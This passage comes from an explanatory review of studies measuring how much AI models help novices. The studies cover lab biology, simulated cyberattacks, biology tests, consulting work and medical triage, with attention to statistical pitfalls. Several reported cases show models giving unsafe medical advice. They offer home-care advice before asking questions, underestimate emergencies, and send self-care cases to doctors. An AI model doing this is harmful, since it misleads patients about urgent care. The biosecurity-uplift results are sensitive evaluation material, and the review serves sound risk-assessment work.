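| All 77, median forecast | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, mainly because they thought 30% of novices would finish with only the web. They didn't have unusual faith in AI, since their median forecasts with and without it were only 10 points apart, compared with 15 for the whole sample. Perhaps they overestimated novices because people who do this work every day forget how hard it was to learn, although 17 virologists are too few to generalize from.

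The survey also shows how much weight forecasters put on such a trial. Parry and colleagues asked them for the chance that humans would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median answer fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after the forecasters saw the result. In the first survey, they had said their estimate would rise to 0.7% if a repeat found that 25% of novices finished with models and 5% finished without them.

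### Mistakes made before the bench

One popular explanation for why so few people with models finished was that they lacked tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. A chatbot can describe how to handle cells, but people don't gain the manual skill by reading the description.

The first analysis of the DNA assembly task seemed to support this. Participants had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do entirely on a computer, and then carry out the work at the bench. Sixty people in the model group requested materials, and the researchers recorded 56 of them as having requested the right ones. Only 12 went on to produce what the task required, so nearly all the failures appeared to happen at the bench.

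Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, looked again at those records for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and for RAND. They found that many of the 56 had requested several items, only some of which were right. The researchers then went through participants' laboratory notebooks to see what each person had actually used in their last attempt. Counting the people who never requested anything, the two versions compare as follows:

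| Outcome for the 77 people with models | First analysis | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 | 17 |
| Chose the wrong materials or method | 4 | 31 |
| Chose correctly but did not succeed | 44 | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |

So only 29 people could have succeeded at the hands-on step, and 12 of them (41%) did. The first analysis implied a success rate of 21%. About two-thirds of those who requested materials and failed had already made mistakes on paper.

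The 41% may overstate novices' manual skills. People who planned correctly were probably more capable or careful than the rest, and those who planned badly might also have failed at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues say only that the rate could be as high as 41%. The figures also cover only the model group, so they can't show whether people with models made more or fewer planning mistakes than people with only the web.

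Even so, the reanalysis considerably weakens the tacit-knowledge explanation. Picking the right items from a list is not a manual skill, and a model with the relevant information should be able to do it. In the transcripts, the models often gave wrong advice. Better models can correct that, but they would help only a little if the main obstacle were a lack of manual skill.

The reanalysis also does not show that expertise was unnecessary. An experienced molecular biologist would have been more likely to notice a bad plan before spending days on it. Many of these novices lacked the knowledge to check what the model told them, and that knowledge is ordinary, teachable domain expertise.

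### How hard are the manual skills?

*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) objects to treating everything a novice lacks as one barrier. It distinguishes between muscle memory, judgement that experts could write down but seldom do, and knowledge spread across a team. It also ranks laboratory skills by how long people take to learn them. Basic manual techniques take days with supervision or weeks without, running a whole procedure reliably takes weeks to months, and diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years.

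Their evidence for the easy end of the scale includes the 131,500 biology degrees that American universities awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter a yearly genetic-engineering competition. Most of those people had teachers, so these numbers are weak evidence of what someone could do alone. The laboratory trial is better evidence because its participants had no teacher. More than half of the control group still learned to grow cells within eight weeks.

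Of the 29 people who had the right plan for assembling DNA, 17 did not succeed. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which suggests that watching someone do the work taught them things that text did not. Manual skill therefore seems to be an obstacle, but a smaller one than the first analysis implied.

### Writing a plan and carrying it out

The most favourable result for the models comes from the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. The report describes a study in which people without expertise wrote a laboratory protocol, or step-by-step instructions, for recovering a virus. Those using leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. The confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 7.9, so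 chance is a very unlikely explanation.

An odds ratio of 4.7 means that one group's odds of success, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are 4.7 times the other's. The ratio of their success rates is smaller. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, their odds would be 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of 1.175, or a success rate of 54%, which is 2.7 times as high. The ratio of success rates approaches 4.7 only when success is rare in both groups. AISI gives the odds ratio for this study without the two success rates, so readers can't tell how many novices wrote a feasible protocol.

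The task was also quite different from the one in the laboratory trial. AISI scores protocols out of ten and treats anything below five as infeasible, because it lacks at least one essential component. Staff checked the scale by trying selected protocols in a laboratory. A novice with a feasible protocol still has to obtain the right materials, carry out each step and work out what went wrong when a step fails. Zhang and colleagues found that models also improve scores on written biology tests, but those tests likewise involve no laboratory work.

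In the reanalysis of the DNA task, the planning itself went wrong, so we can't conclude that models help people plan but not act. The difference may lie in how exact the plan has to be. A protocol can score well on a ten-point scale despite minor faults, whereas one wrong item from the list was enough to ruin the DNA assembly. AISI's own tests of models in 2025 are consistent with this, as the models could find the genetic sequences they needed but struggled to put a complete DNA design together.

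AISI also reports that, in its internal studies, novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed. It gives no numbers for these studies, so it is hard to tell how much they conflict with the Active Site result. Determined people could also both ask more questions and try harder, which would explain the link between consulting the model and success. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between the two for growing cells, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule one out.

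### The cybersecurity trial

AISI also commissioned the other large trial, described in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). RAND gave 157 people simulated attacks to complete between September 2025 and January 2026. Half had access to models such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and half had no AI. The researchers sorted participants into skill tiers so they could compare how much the models helped novices and people with a technical background.

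Participants attempted three attack chains, each a series of challenges leading to a complete attack. Nearly everybody failed the two harder ones, with or without a model, so those chains provide almost no evidence about uplift. On the easiest chain, the models raised novices' completion rate by 18 percentage points and technical participants' by 5.

Those two figures suggest that a model narrows the gap between novices and people who know the field. The evidence for that is thin. Across the tiers and chains, the uplift estimates were generally not statistically significant, and the comparison between tiers is less certain than either estimate on its own. Suppose there were just two tiers of equal size, giving about 39 people in each of four groups, and a fifth of each group finished the chain. The standard error of the difference between the two gains would be:

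√(4 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 39) ≈ 0.13

The gap is 13 percentage points. A gap this large would occur fairly often even if the models helped both tiers equally.

Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that the model gave people enough basic skill or motivation to begin and keep going, rather than improving their work equally at every stage. In the laboratory trial, participants with models similarly began more of the tasks and got further into them. If this pattern holds, models may increase the number of people who attempt difficult work more than the number who finish it.

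The RAND team also measured speed. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with a model, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but neither result was statistically significant. Comparing only people who finished can also understate how much a model helps. If it helps some slower people finish who would otherwise have given up, their times count only in the group that had the model.

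Refusals held some participants back. Half of those with models had at least one request refused, and 40% of that half needed three or more follow-ups. The laboratory trial had its filters switched off, so it measured something slightly different. Its results are closer to what the models could do for a novice, while the results of the trial with refusals are closer to what a member of the public would have got from them at the time.

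### Would 2026 models change the result?

No published trial appears to have given novices 2026 models and followed them through laboratory work yet. METR's November pilot used one of these models, Claude Fable 5, but did not test novices.

The nearest thing to evidence is the reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues, which found that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes that misled participants in 2025. It also found that the newer models handle poor prompts much better, which could matter a lot to novices, who often don't know which details a model needs. But both findings concern the quality of the models' answers, and nobody has yet observed new participants acting on those answers.

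Models also still make mistakes when planning experiments. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests them on designing molecular cloning experiments, the same general kind of work as the DNA assembly task. The strongest model tested, GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6% overall and passed 27% of the tasks that required a full protocol. The failures seldom came from missing basic knowledge. Many were near misses, with errors that an experienced molecular biologist would routinely catch, and the paper concludes that experts still need to review the models' protocols. These tasks require a complete design, which is harder than choosing from a supplied list, so a model that does badly on them could still have saved many of the Active Site participants from their mistakes.

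With better planning advice, about 11% of the model group might have finished the whole core sequence. That is well above the control group's 6.6% but far below the 20% that the trial needed for a good chance of detecting a difference. The estimate assumes that all 60 people who requested materials would have chosen correctly and that 41% of them would then have succeeded at the bench, so about 25 would have assembled the DNA instead of 12. It also assumes that a third of those 25, or eight people, would have finished the whole core sequence, as four of the 12 did.

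Forecasters expect even less. After learning the 2025 result, those surveyed by Parry and colleagues gave a median forecast of 7% for the model group in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. The 7% forecast looks low because it was made before the reanalysis came out and because forecasters have often underestimated how fast models improve on benchmarks.

One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR (2026), gives an uplift of 15 percentage points as an example of a result that would clarify the risk. A repeat of the trial with the same number of participants would probably detect an uplift that large. Detecting a rise from 6.6% to 11% would require roughly 500 people in each arm, by the formula above.

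Testing the planning step separately would take far less work. With the 2025 models, 29 of the 60 people who requested materials (48%) ended up with a workable plan. If newer models raised that to 80%, researchers could detect the improvement with about 25 people using each generation of model, without anyone spending eight weeks at a lab bench.

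## Do novices with a model perform as well as experts?

Novices can improve a great deal with a model and still perform well below experts. On some written tasks, novices with models have matched or beaten experts without AI. Few studies have also given experts the model, and those studies don't show that the experts' lead disappears.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equal

Suppose 52 of 100 novices with a model succeed at a task, compared with 55 of 100 experts. A gap of 3 points could easily be luck, so a press release might say that novices now perform as well as experts. The 95% confidence interval for the difference shows what else could be true:

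difference = 0.52 − 0.55 = −0.03

standard error = √(0.52 × 0.48 / 100 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 100) ≈ 0.07

95% interval = −0.03 ± 1.96 × 0.07 ≈ −0.17 to 0.11

The novices could be 11 points better than the experts or 17 points worse, and the study is too small to say which.

Smaller studies are even less informative. If 4 of 10 novices and 7 of 10 experts succeed, the 30-point gap is not statistically significant. Someone who wanted to report that expertise makes no significant difference could do so by testing very few people.

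Medical researchers have a standard method for this problem, the non-inferiority test. They use it, for example, to show that a cheaper drug is not much worse than the usual one. Before collecting data, they choose a margin, the largest shortfall they would accept. The new drug passes only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies above that limit. With a 10-point margin, the interval for the novices' score minus the experts' score has to stay above −10. In the example it goes down to −17, so the novices fail the test. That doesn't prove they are worse than experts, since the interval also includes zero.

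Passing usually takes a lot of people. If novices and experts both truly succeed 55% of the time, researchers need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of passing with a 10-point margin:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 / 0.10² ≈ 388

A 5-point margin would require about 1,550 per group. If the novices really are 3 points worse, as in the example, even the 10-point margin requires about 800.

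The right margin depends partly on how serious a mistake would be. A marketing team might not mind if novices' outlines are acceptable 10 points less often than experts', but a hospital would mind that gap very much in dose calculations. The margin should also be much smaller than the lead experts have without AI. In the invented example used earlier, unaided experts lead unaided novices by 45 points, so with a margin of 50, novices could pass without any help from the model.

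In a very large trial, by contrast, novices can do clearly worse than experts and still pass. With 5,000 people in each group and the same success rates of 52% and 55%, the interval would run from about −5 to −1 percentage points, which is entirely below zero but within a 10-point margin. Researchers should therefore publish the interval as well as the pass-or-fail result, so that readers can apply a stricter margin.

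Careless work makes a non-inferiority trial easier to pass, because vague grading or wrongly classified participants tend to make novices and experts look alike, which is the result the researchers hope for. In a trial that looks for a difference, the same faults tend to hide it, so researchers have a reason to be careful.

The result also depends on what the experts are allowed to use. In the invented example, unaided experts are 5 points ahead of novices with a model. With 1,000 people per group, the novices would pass, because the interval would run from about −9 to −1. They would be 30 points behind experts who also had the model.

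### Biology questions on paper

In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues, from Scale AI (a data company), SecureBio and several universities, compared novices with and without AI models on eight sets of biology tasks. Ten people, mostly with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered written questions over two months, switching between using models and using only the web. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds, all able to program in Python, did longer coding and design tasks. Each usually did a single task, either with models or without.

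Novices did better with models on seven of the eight sets. The exception was a long virology design task, on which those with models scored 53% and those without scored 58%. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for that task, which probably left less for the models to add.

Across all the tasks, the researchers estimate that models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. They describe this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio, as the label on its confidence interval (2.63 to 6.87) shows. Accuracy of 5% means odds of 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, which is an accuracy of 0.219 / 1.219, or 18%. So novices with a model were right about three and a half times as often as novices without one. If they had been right 4.16 times as often, their accuracy would have been about 21%.

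The two measures are fairly close here but can differ much more. On one of the coding tasks, the average score was 16.7% without models and 77.8% with them. The second score is 4.7 times the first, but the odds ratio is about 17 if we treat the scores as success rates.

Zhang and colleagues had expert scores for four of the eight sets, and novices with models beat the experts on three of them. The table gives the scores for two of those three and for the set on which the experts won. The intervals are my own rough estimates, which assume that two novices with models answered each question (the most the design allows) and ignore any uncertainty in the experts' scores.

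| Test | Novices with models | Experts without AI | Difference in points (rough 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 31.0% | 10.3 (−0.5 to 21.1) |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7% | 22.2% | 5.5 (−2.5 to 13.5) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 32.5% | −7.2 (−16.7 to 2.3) |

All three intervals include zero, so none of these tests shows a clear difference between the novices and the experts. With a 10-point margin, the novices would pass a non-inferiority test on the first two and fail it on the third. The real intervals are wider, because the same ten people answered all the questions and one unusually able participant could raise several scores. A 10-point margin is also generous for the virology test, where experts lead unaided novices by only 17 points. Novices with a model could trail experts by more than half of that gap and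 still pass.

Even so, under the study's conditions, people with degrees in English or film did about as well as specialists, or better, on the pathogen and virology tests.

Those conditions favoured the novices. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and couldn't ask colleagues, while the novices had up to 90 minutes on each of the three tests in the table. Time alone doesn't explain the scores of the novices with models, because the novices without models had just as long and hardly improved as they worked. But people with models improved over time on most of the tests, and the experts might have improved too with the full 90 minutes.

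The study also had no group of experts using the models, so it didn't measure whether expertise still helps people with AI access. On the molecular biology test, a model working alone scored 49.2%, about 17 points more than experts without AI. An expert who copied the model's answers would have matched its score, and one who could spot some of its mistakes would have scored higher.

The blog post *Novice Uplift?*, written with help from several AI models, argues that the headline is overstated. It points out that 17% is still a low level of competence, the sample was small and uneven, and only the long virology task was really dual-use (useful for both peaceful and harmful purposes).

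The complaint about low accuracy is weaker than it looks because the questions were very hard. Experts scored only 22 to 33% on the tests in the table. The complaint about dangerous content matters for judging the risk of misuse, but harmless questions can still show whether novices match experts. The small sample is the most serious problem for this comparison, since ten people can't represent novices in general.

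*Novice Uplift?* also suggests that the effect was larger than in earlier studies by AI companies because of generous time limits of up to 13 hours. This seems unlikely to be the main reason, since the 13-hour task was the one on which models didn't help, and the written tests with large gains had much shorter limits.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only digital work, and they call its relevance to physical laboratories an urgent open question. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, compares their results with the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which models made no clear difference. It concludes that the intellectual obstacles to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones. That conclusion fits the main results of the two studies, but the reanalysis of the laboratory trial found that many novices with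 models had made planning mistakes before any manual work began.

The commentary also describes a case that neither study covers, in which a novice uses AI to design an experiment and trained staff or an automated laboratory carries it out. The novice wouldn't need the manual skills, so the quality of the plan would matter even more.

### Consultants doing data science

Wiles and colleagues' experiment with management consultants is larger than the biology study and has a clearer expert baseline. They ran it at Boston Consulting Group in March and April 2024. They randomly assigned 986 consultants to two groups; 573 began the experiment and 487 submitted both tasks. The later manuscript gives the sample size as 573, although most of the results come from the 487. Wiles lists the paper as in press at *Nature Human Behaviour*.

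One group had GPT-4, the leading ChatGPT model at the time, and a short course in using it for technical problems. The other group had a similar course in using Google and sites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Each consultant did two of three 90-minute tasks: cleaning and analysing data in Python, answering questions about statistics, and building a model to predict football results. The researchers chose tasks that ChatGPT got wrong if a user just gave it the task. For comparison, 44 of the firm's data scientists did the same tasks without AI.

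| Task | Consultants without ChatGPT, compared with data scientists | Consultants with ChatGPT, compared with data scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | −63 points | −14 points |
| Statistics | −32 points | −12 points |
| Prediction | −43 points | −26 points |

ChatGPT helped on every task, and most on coding. The coding scores are the share of necessary steps each person got right, which is a more lenient measure than whether the program worked. Only five consultants with ChatGPT got everything right, and nobody without it did.

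In an early version of the paper, *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues made the statistical mistake described above. They wrote that consultants with ChatGPT did "just as well" as data scientists on the coding task, because the 95% interval around the consultants' average included the data scientists' score. But the consultants' average was 14 points lower, so a symmetrical interval that included a gap of zero must also have included a gap of 28 points. The data were just as compatible with a 28-point gap as with no gap, and the consultants would have failed a non-inferiority test even with a 20-point margin.

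The later manuscript drops that claim and says the researchers can reject the hypothesis that consultants with ChatGPT performed as well as data scientists. It still says that consultants with some coding experience did "just as well" on coding and statistics. In the early version, they were about 5 points behind on both. That is much closer than consultants overall, but the subgroup is smaller than the whole sample, so its interval is probably wider. The consultants with coding experience were still 20 points behind on the prediction task.

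With ChatGPT, the experienced coders came closer to the data scientists on all three tasks than the consultants as a whole did, which suggests that a little relevant knowledge helps a lot. But people who have learned to code may also be better at this kind of work for other reasons.

After the tasks, everyone answered technical questions on similar topics without ChatGPT. The consultants who had used it had produced much better work on the tasks, but they did no better than the control group on the questions, so there was no sign that they had learned to do the work themselves. Wiles and colleagues therefore compare the model to an exoskeleton, which makes a person stronger only while they wear it. The consultants who had used ChatGPT were also worse than the control group at predicting which problems it could solve.

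Each person did only two 90-minute tasks, so these results don't rule out learning over a longer period. GPT-4 is also very old by current standards, and a 2026 model could probably do much more of this work alone, so the sizes of the gaps are out of date. A repeat of the study should also let the data scientists use the model.

### When the experts have the model too

Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Wall Effect*, gave experts and outsiders at a large British firm the same AI tool. They tested whether the tool helps people less the further they work from their own occupation, a gap they call "knowledge distance". Rand (2026), in *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*, identifies the firm as IG Group, a financial trading company, and reports the main numbers.

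The task was to produce an article about investing for the company's website. It was part of the normal job of the 12 web analysts who took part. The 26 marketing specialists did related work but, as Fortune (2026) explains, didn't usually write such articles. The other 40 participants were software developers and data scientists, whose jobs had nothing to do with writing for the website. Everyone first outlined an article and then wrote it, and the researchers randomly assigned who could use the AI tool. These are the average grades, out of five, of the people who had it:

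| Group | Outline | Finished article |
|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 4.05 | 3.42 |

With AI, the three groups produced outlines of similar quality, but the technology specialists' articles scored about half a point lower than the other groups'. Vendraminelli and colleagues call the point at which AI can no longer close the gap a "GenAI wall". One of the researchers, Edward McFowland, thinks the marketing specialists were better at finding the information they needed and using it to fill gaps. An outline also follows a fairly standard template, which would suit people used to structured work.

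A simpler explanation is that the marketing specialists were better writers. The graders marked clarity and writing competence, and a data scientist at a trading company may well know as much about investing as someone in marketing. If so, the gap comes more from experience of writing for the public than from knowledge of investing. That experience is still a kind of expertise that the AI tool didn't replace.

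The groups are too small to show that marketing specialists with AI write as well as web analysts. If half of each group had the tool (6 analysts and 13 marketing specialists) and grades within each group have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the 95% interval for the difference between the two groups would extend about 0.6 points either side of the observed 0.04. That interval includes a gap as large as the one between the technology specialists and the analysts. The evidence for the wall is better. If we combine the analysts and marketing specialists and compare them with 20 technology specialists, the gap is 0.51 points and the interval would extend only about 0.4 points either side.

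Writing the article also took much less time with AI, an average of 22 minutes compared with 87 minutes without it. An employer might accept a slightly worse article to save an hour of someone's time, but the time saved should not count toward a claim that the articles are equally good.

A much larger experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble also gave AI to people with different amounts of relevant experience. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) had 791 employees spend a day developing product ideas for their own business units between May and July 2024. The employees worked alone or in pairs, with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Expert graders, who didn't know which condition each idea came from, rated the quality of the ideas from one to ten. People working alone scored 0.37 standard deviations higher with AI than without it, an improvement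 of about 10%.

For some of the employees, product development was a core part of the job. Others worked in the same business unit but did it less often. The paper says that the less experienced employees, working alone with AI, performed at a level comparable to pairs with at least one experienced member. The table shows the average quality for each group, in standard deviations above or below the average for all employees working alone without AI:

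| | Alone, no AI | Alone with AI | Pair, no AI | Pair with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product development not a core task | −0.01 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| Product development a core task | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

The 0.32 for less experienced people with AI matches the 0.32 for experienced pairs without it, but the standard errors in the paper imply an interval of roughly 0.27 either side of zero for the difference. That margin is almost as large as the whole advantage that an experienced pair had over an experienced person working alone. The two groups could perform equally well, or the AI users could lack most of that advantage.

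More surprisingly, the first column shows that among people working alone without AI, those with product development experience scored almost exactly the same as those without it, so there was practically no expert lead for the model to close. With AI, the experienced people scored 0.13 higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI could have helped either group more, so we can't tell from these data whether it narrows the gap between novices and experts.

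None of these participants were novices in the usual sense. They had worked at the company for about eleven years on average, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues describe all of them as experts in its business, so even a less experienced employee in the baby-care division knows a lot about nappies.

The experiment also tested whether AI helps people work outside their own function. Without AI, research staff working alone tended to propose technical ideas, while commercial staff tended to propose ideas about marketing and sales. With AI, this difference largely disappeared, and quality didn't depend on how technical an idea was. Much of this change may have come from the model's own writing, because many participants kept more than three-quarters of its sentences in their final proposals.

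Proposing a technical idea is also much easier than doing technical work, and nobody had to build a product. The graders judged how technical each proposal was and how good it seemed, and AI made no significant difference to their feasibility ratings. To find out whether commercial staff with AI can do a researcher's job, the company would have to give commercial staff and researchers the same technical problem, let both groups use the model, and check whose solutions work.

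## Why do people get less from a model than it achieves alone?

People often do worse with a model than the model does when it gets the task directly. In Zhang and colleagues' biology study, for example, models working alone beat the novices who used them on most of the tests. A user may leave out something the model needs, or may get a good answer and not use it. Telling these explanations apart requires records of the conversations as well as final scores, and a large medical trial from the University of Oxford kept such records.

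### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. The researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults through an online platform and paid them £2.25 each. *Nature Medicine* published the trial in February 2026, but the data are from August to October 2024.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the best course of action for each. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants read a scenario as though it were happening to them and chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. They also named all the medical conditions they considered relevant, which the researchers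 marked correct if at least one was on the doctors' lists.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot running GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group, who could use any method they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service site. Each group produced 600 answers.

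| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| A relevant condition comes up in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The user's final answer includes one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| The user chooses the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

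The control group, working without a chatbot, named a relevant condition in 47% of cases, according to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*. People using a chatbot did about 12 points worse, a difference far too large to be due to chance. They were also less likely to name one of the serious conditions that the doctors had flagged. All four groups chose the right course of action about 43% of the time.

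People named conditions better with online searches or their own judgement than with chatbots, but chatbots made no clear difference to how well they chose a course of action. In a plain-language summary, Bean and colleagues conclude more broadly that people are better off using online searches or their own judgement. GPT-4o's users were still more likely than the control group to say they would recommend chatbots for medical questions.

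The models could also help less with choosing a course of action. Alone, they chose correctly 56.3% of the time on average, so a person who always copied the model would have scored only about 13 percentage points above the control group. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of such decisions and also found a modest advantage for models, which scored between 57.8% and 76.0% alone, compared with 47.3% to 62.4% for people without medical training.

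### Where the right answers got lost

When the models had the full scenario, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of their conversations with users, and fewer than 34.5% of the users' final answers included one. The rate was therefore about 26 percentage points lower in the conversations than when the models worked alone, and it fell by at least 34 more between the conversations and the final answers.

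To find out why, the researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and only seven of these users mentioned more symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. These facts were all in the scenario text, and a person with medical knowledge would have known that they mattered.

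The models made mistakes too. Sometimes they focused on one unimportant detail in a message, such as a mention of Saudi Arabia, or started with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones as the user gave more details. Two people given the brain-bleed scenario told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second person had said that the headache came on suddenly. That is an important clue, but the model could have asked the first person about it.

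Users often left out the right condition even when the model had suggested it. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random. Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition more often than the other two models, but its users named the fewest relevant conditions on average.

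The marking rule somewhat exaggerates this last loss. A list counted as correct if it contained one match, so longer lists had an advantage, and a user who copied every suggestion would have scored 66 to 73%. But the control group was marked by the same rule and still did better.

Participants did not have to describe symptoms themselves in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025). In March 2024, the researchers asked 600 people in Germany whether a written case called for emergency care, a doctor's appointment or self-care. They then entered the case into ChatGPT or the symptom-checking app Ada, showed participants the result and asked them again. Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada but stayed at about 54% with ChatGPT. Most people kept their original answer, including 83% of those who read ChatGPT's advice.

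In separate interviews, some people complained of too much information, and one said that ChatGPT had confused them by listing the worst possibilities first. Others liked Ada's estimates of how common each cause was, such as 4 out of 100 people. Clearer results may therefore have helped Ada's users, but Ada may simply have given better advice. In cases that needed only self-care, participants' accuracy fell from 16% to 8% after they read ChatGPT's answer, which suggests that ChatGPT was sending people to the doctor unnecessarily.

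### Could cheaper tests have predicted this?

Developers usually test medical models on exam questions, which cost much less than a trial. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios, taken from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models mostly passed, but their scores had little relationship to how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

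The researchers also replaced the participants with simulated patients. They gave GPT-4o a scenario, told it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, and had it consult each of the three models. Over 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time. Both figures are well above those for real people.

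The simulated patients also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. Real people given the same scenario and model varied much more.

A test that gives everyone too high a score can still be useful if it identifies the harder scenarios. Bean and colleagues tested this by fitting a line to the scores of simulated and real users. A slope of 1 would mean that a scenario 10 points easier for simulated users was also 10 points easier for real users. The slopes were 0.20 to 0.33 for choosing a course of action and −0.17 to −0.01 for naming conditions. These estimates are rough because there were only ten scenarios per model, but their margins of error rule out a slope of 1 in every case.

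### Was the comparison fair?

The models working alone had an easier task than the users because they received a full description that doctors had written, while users had to decide which parts of it to pass on. The 60-point gap therefore partly reflects the difficulty of turning an experience into a useful description. This is a good reason not to treat 94.9% as a forecast of what patients will achieve, since people at home don't have a doctor's description to paste in.

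The trial didn't test how well a doctor could have done by interviewing the same participants, but *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1975 study in which doctors read each patient's referral letter and then interviewed them. For 66 of 80 patients, the doctors' diagnosis at that point agreed with the one finally accepted. Patients can evidently supply most of the information needed for a diagnosis when somebody knows what to ask.

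Participants were also acting. They felt no pain, had little at stake, and couldn't answer questions about anything missing from the text. But they could reread a complete account of their symptoms, while a real patient may be frightened or forget something. The gap could therefore be larger or smaller in real life.

The scenarios covered common conditions that people may recognise without help, which probably favoured the control group. The researchers acknowledge that the results might differ for rare diseases.

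The most common objection is that the models were out of date by the time the trial was published. Better medical knowledge alone would not have helped much with naming conditions, since the models already scored 95% when they had all the facts. Newer models could still help if they asked better questions, handled vague descriptions better or gave clearer answers.

### Newer models

*ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* compared 16 ChatGPT models on 45 written cases and found that newer ones were no better overall at recommending a course of action. The best, o1-mini, scored 78%, though these models are now old too.

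OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health for consumers in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* found that the tool underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. Its advice in borderline cases also shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when the description said family or friends had played down the symptoms. Real users may well pass on such remarks, so how they describe their case can affect the advice even if they include every symptom.

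In July 2026, Hua and colleagues tested three models chosen to resemble the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They used four scripted cases in which a patient starts with a vague complaint and reveals the important facts later. In 9 of 12 conversations, the model gave home-care advice before the patient had answered a single question. The models were more likely to start with advice when the complaint sounded harmless, and all three asked questions straight away when the patient complained of chest pain.

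A short instruction to ask questions first reduced those 9 conversations to 0, but the models still didn't always ask the right questions. In one case, a patient with diabetes who had skipped their insulin blamed their vomiting on food poisoning. Even with the instruction, only one of the three models began by asking about long-term illness or medication. The study ran each case only once per model and condition and used no real patients, so it shows how these models can behave, but not how often.

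A much larger trial similar to the Oxford one ended in July 2025, but no results appear to be public yet. Syfrah (2025), a website that republishes trial registrations, lists it as a study of 6,360 people in China who used either DeepSeek or a search engine on 48 written cases. Participants answered before and after using their tool, and the researchers tested doctors and models alone on the same cases, so the study could measure both uplift and the interaction gap.

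When the results appear, readers should check how many people the researchers excluded. Their registered plan was to remove anyone who finished in under three minutes with a search engine or under six minutes with DeepSeek. A chatbot conversation may take longer, but the stricter limit could remove more of the careless participants from the DeepSeek group than from the search group, making the model look more helpful than it was.

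### Models that interview the user

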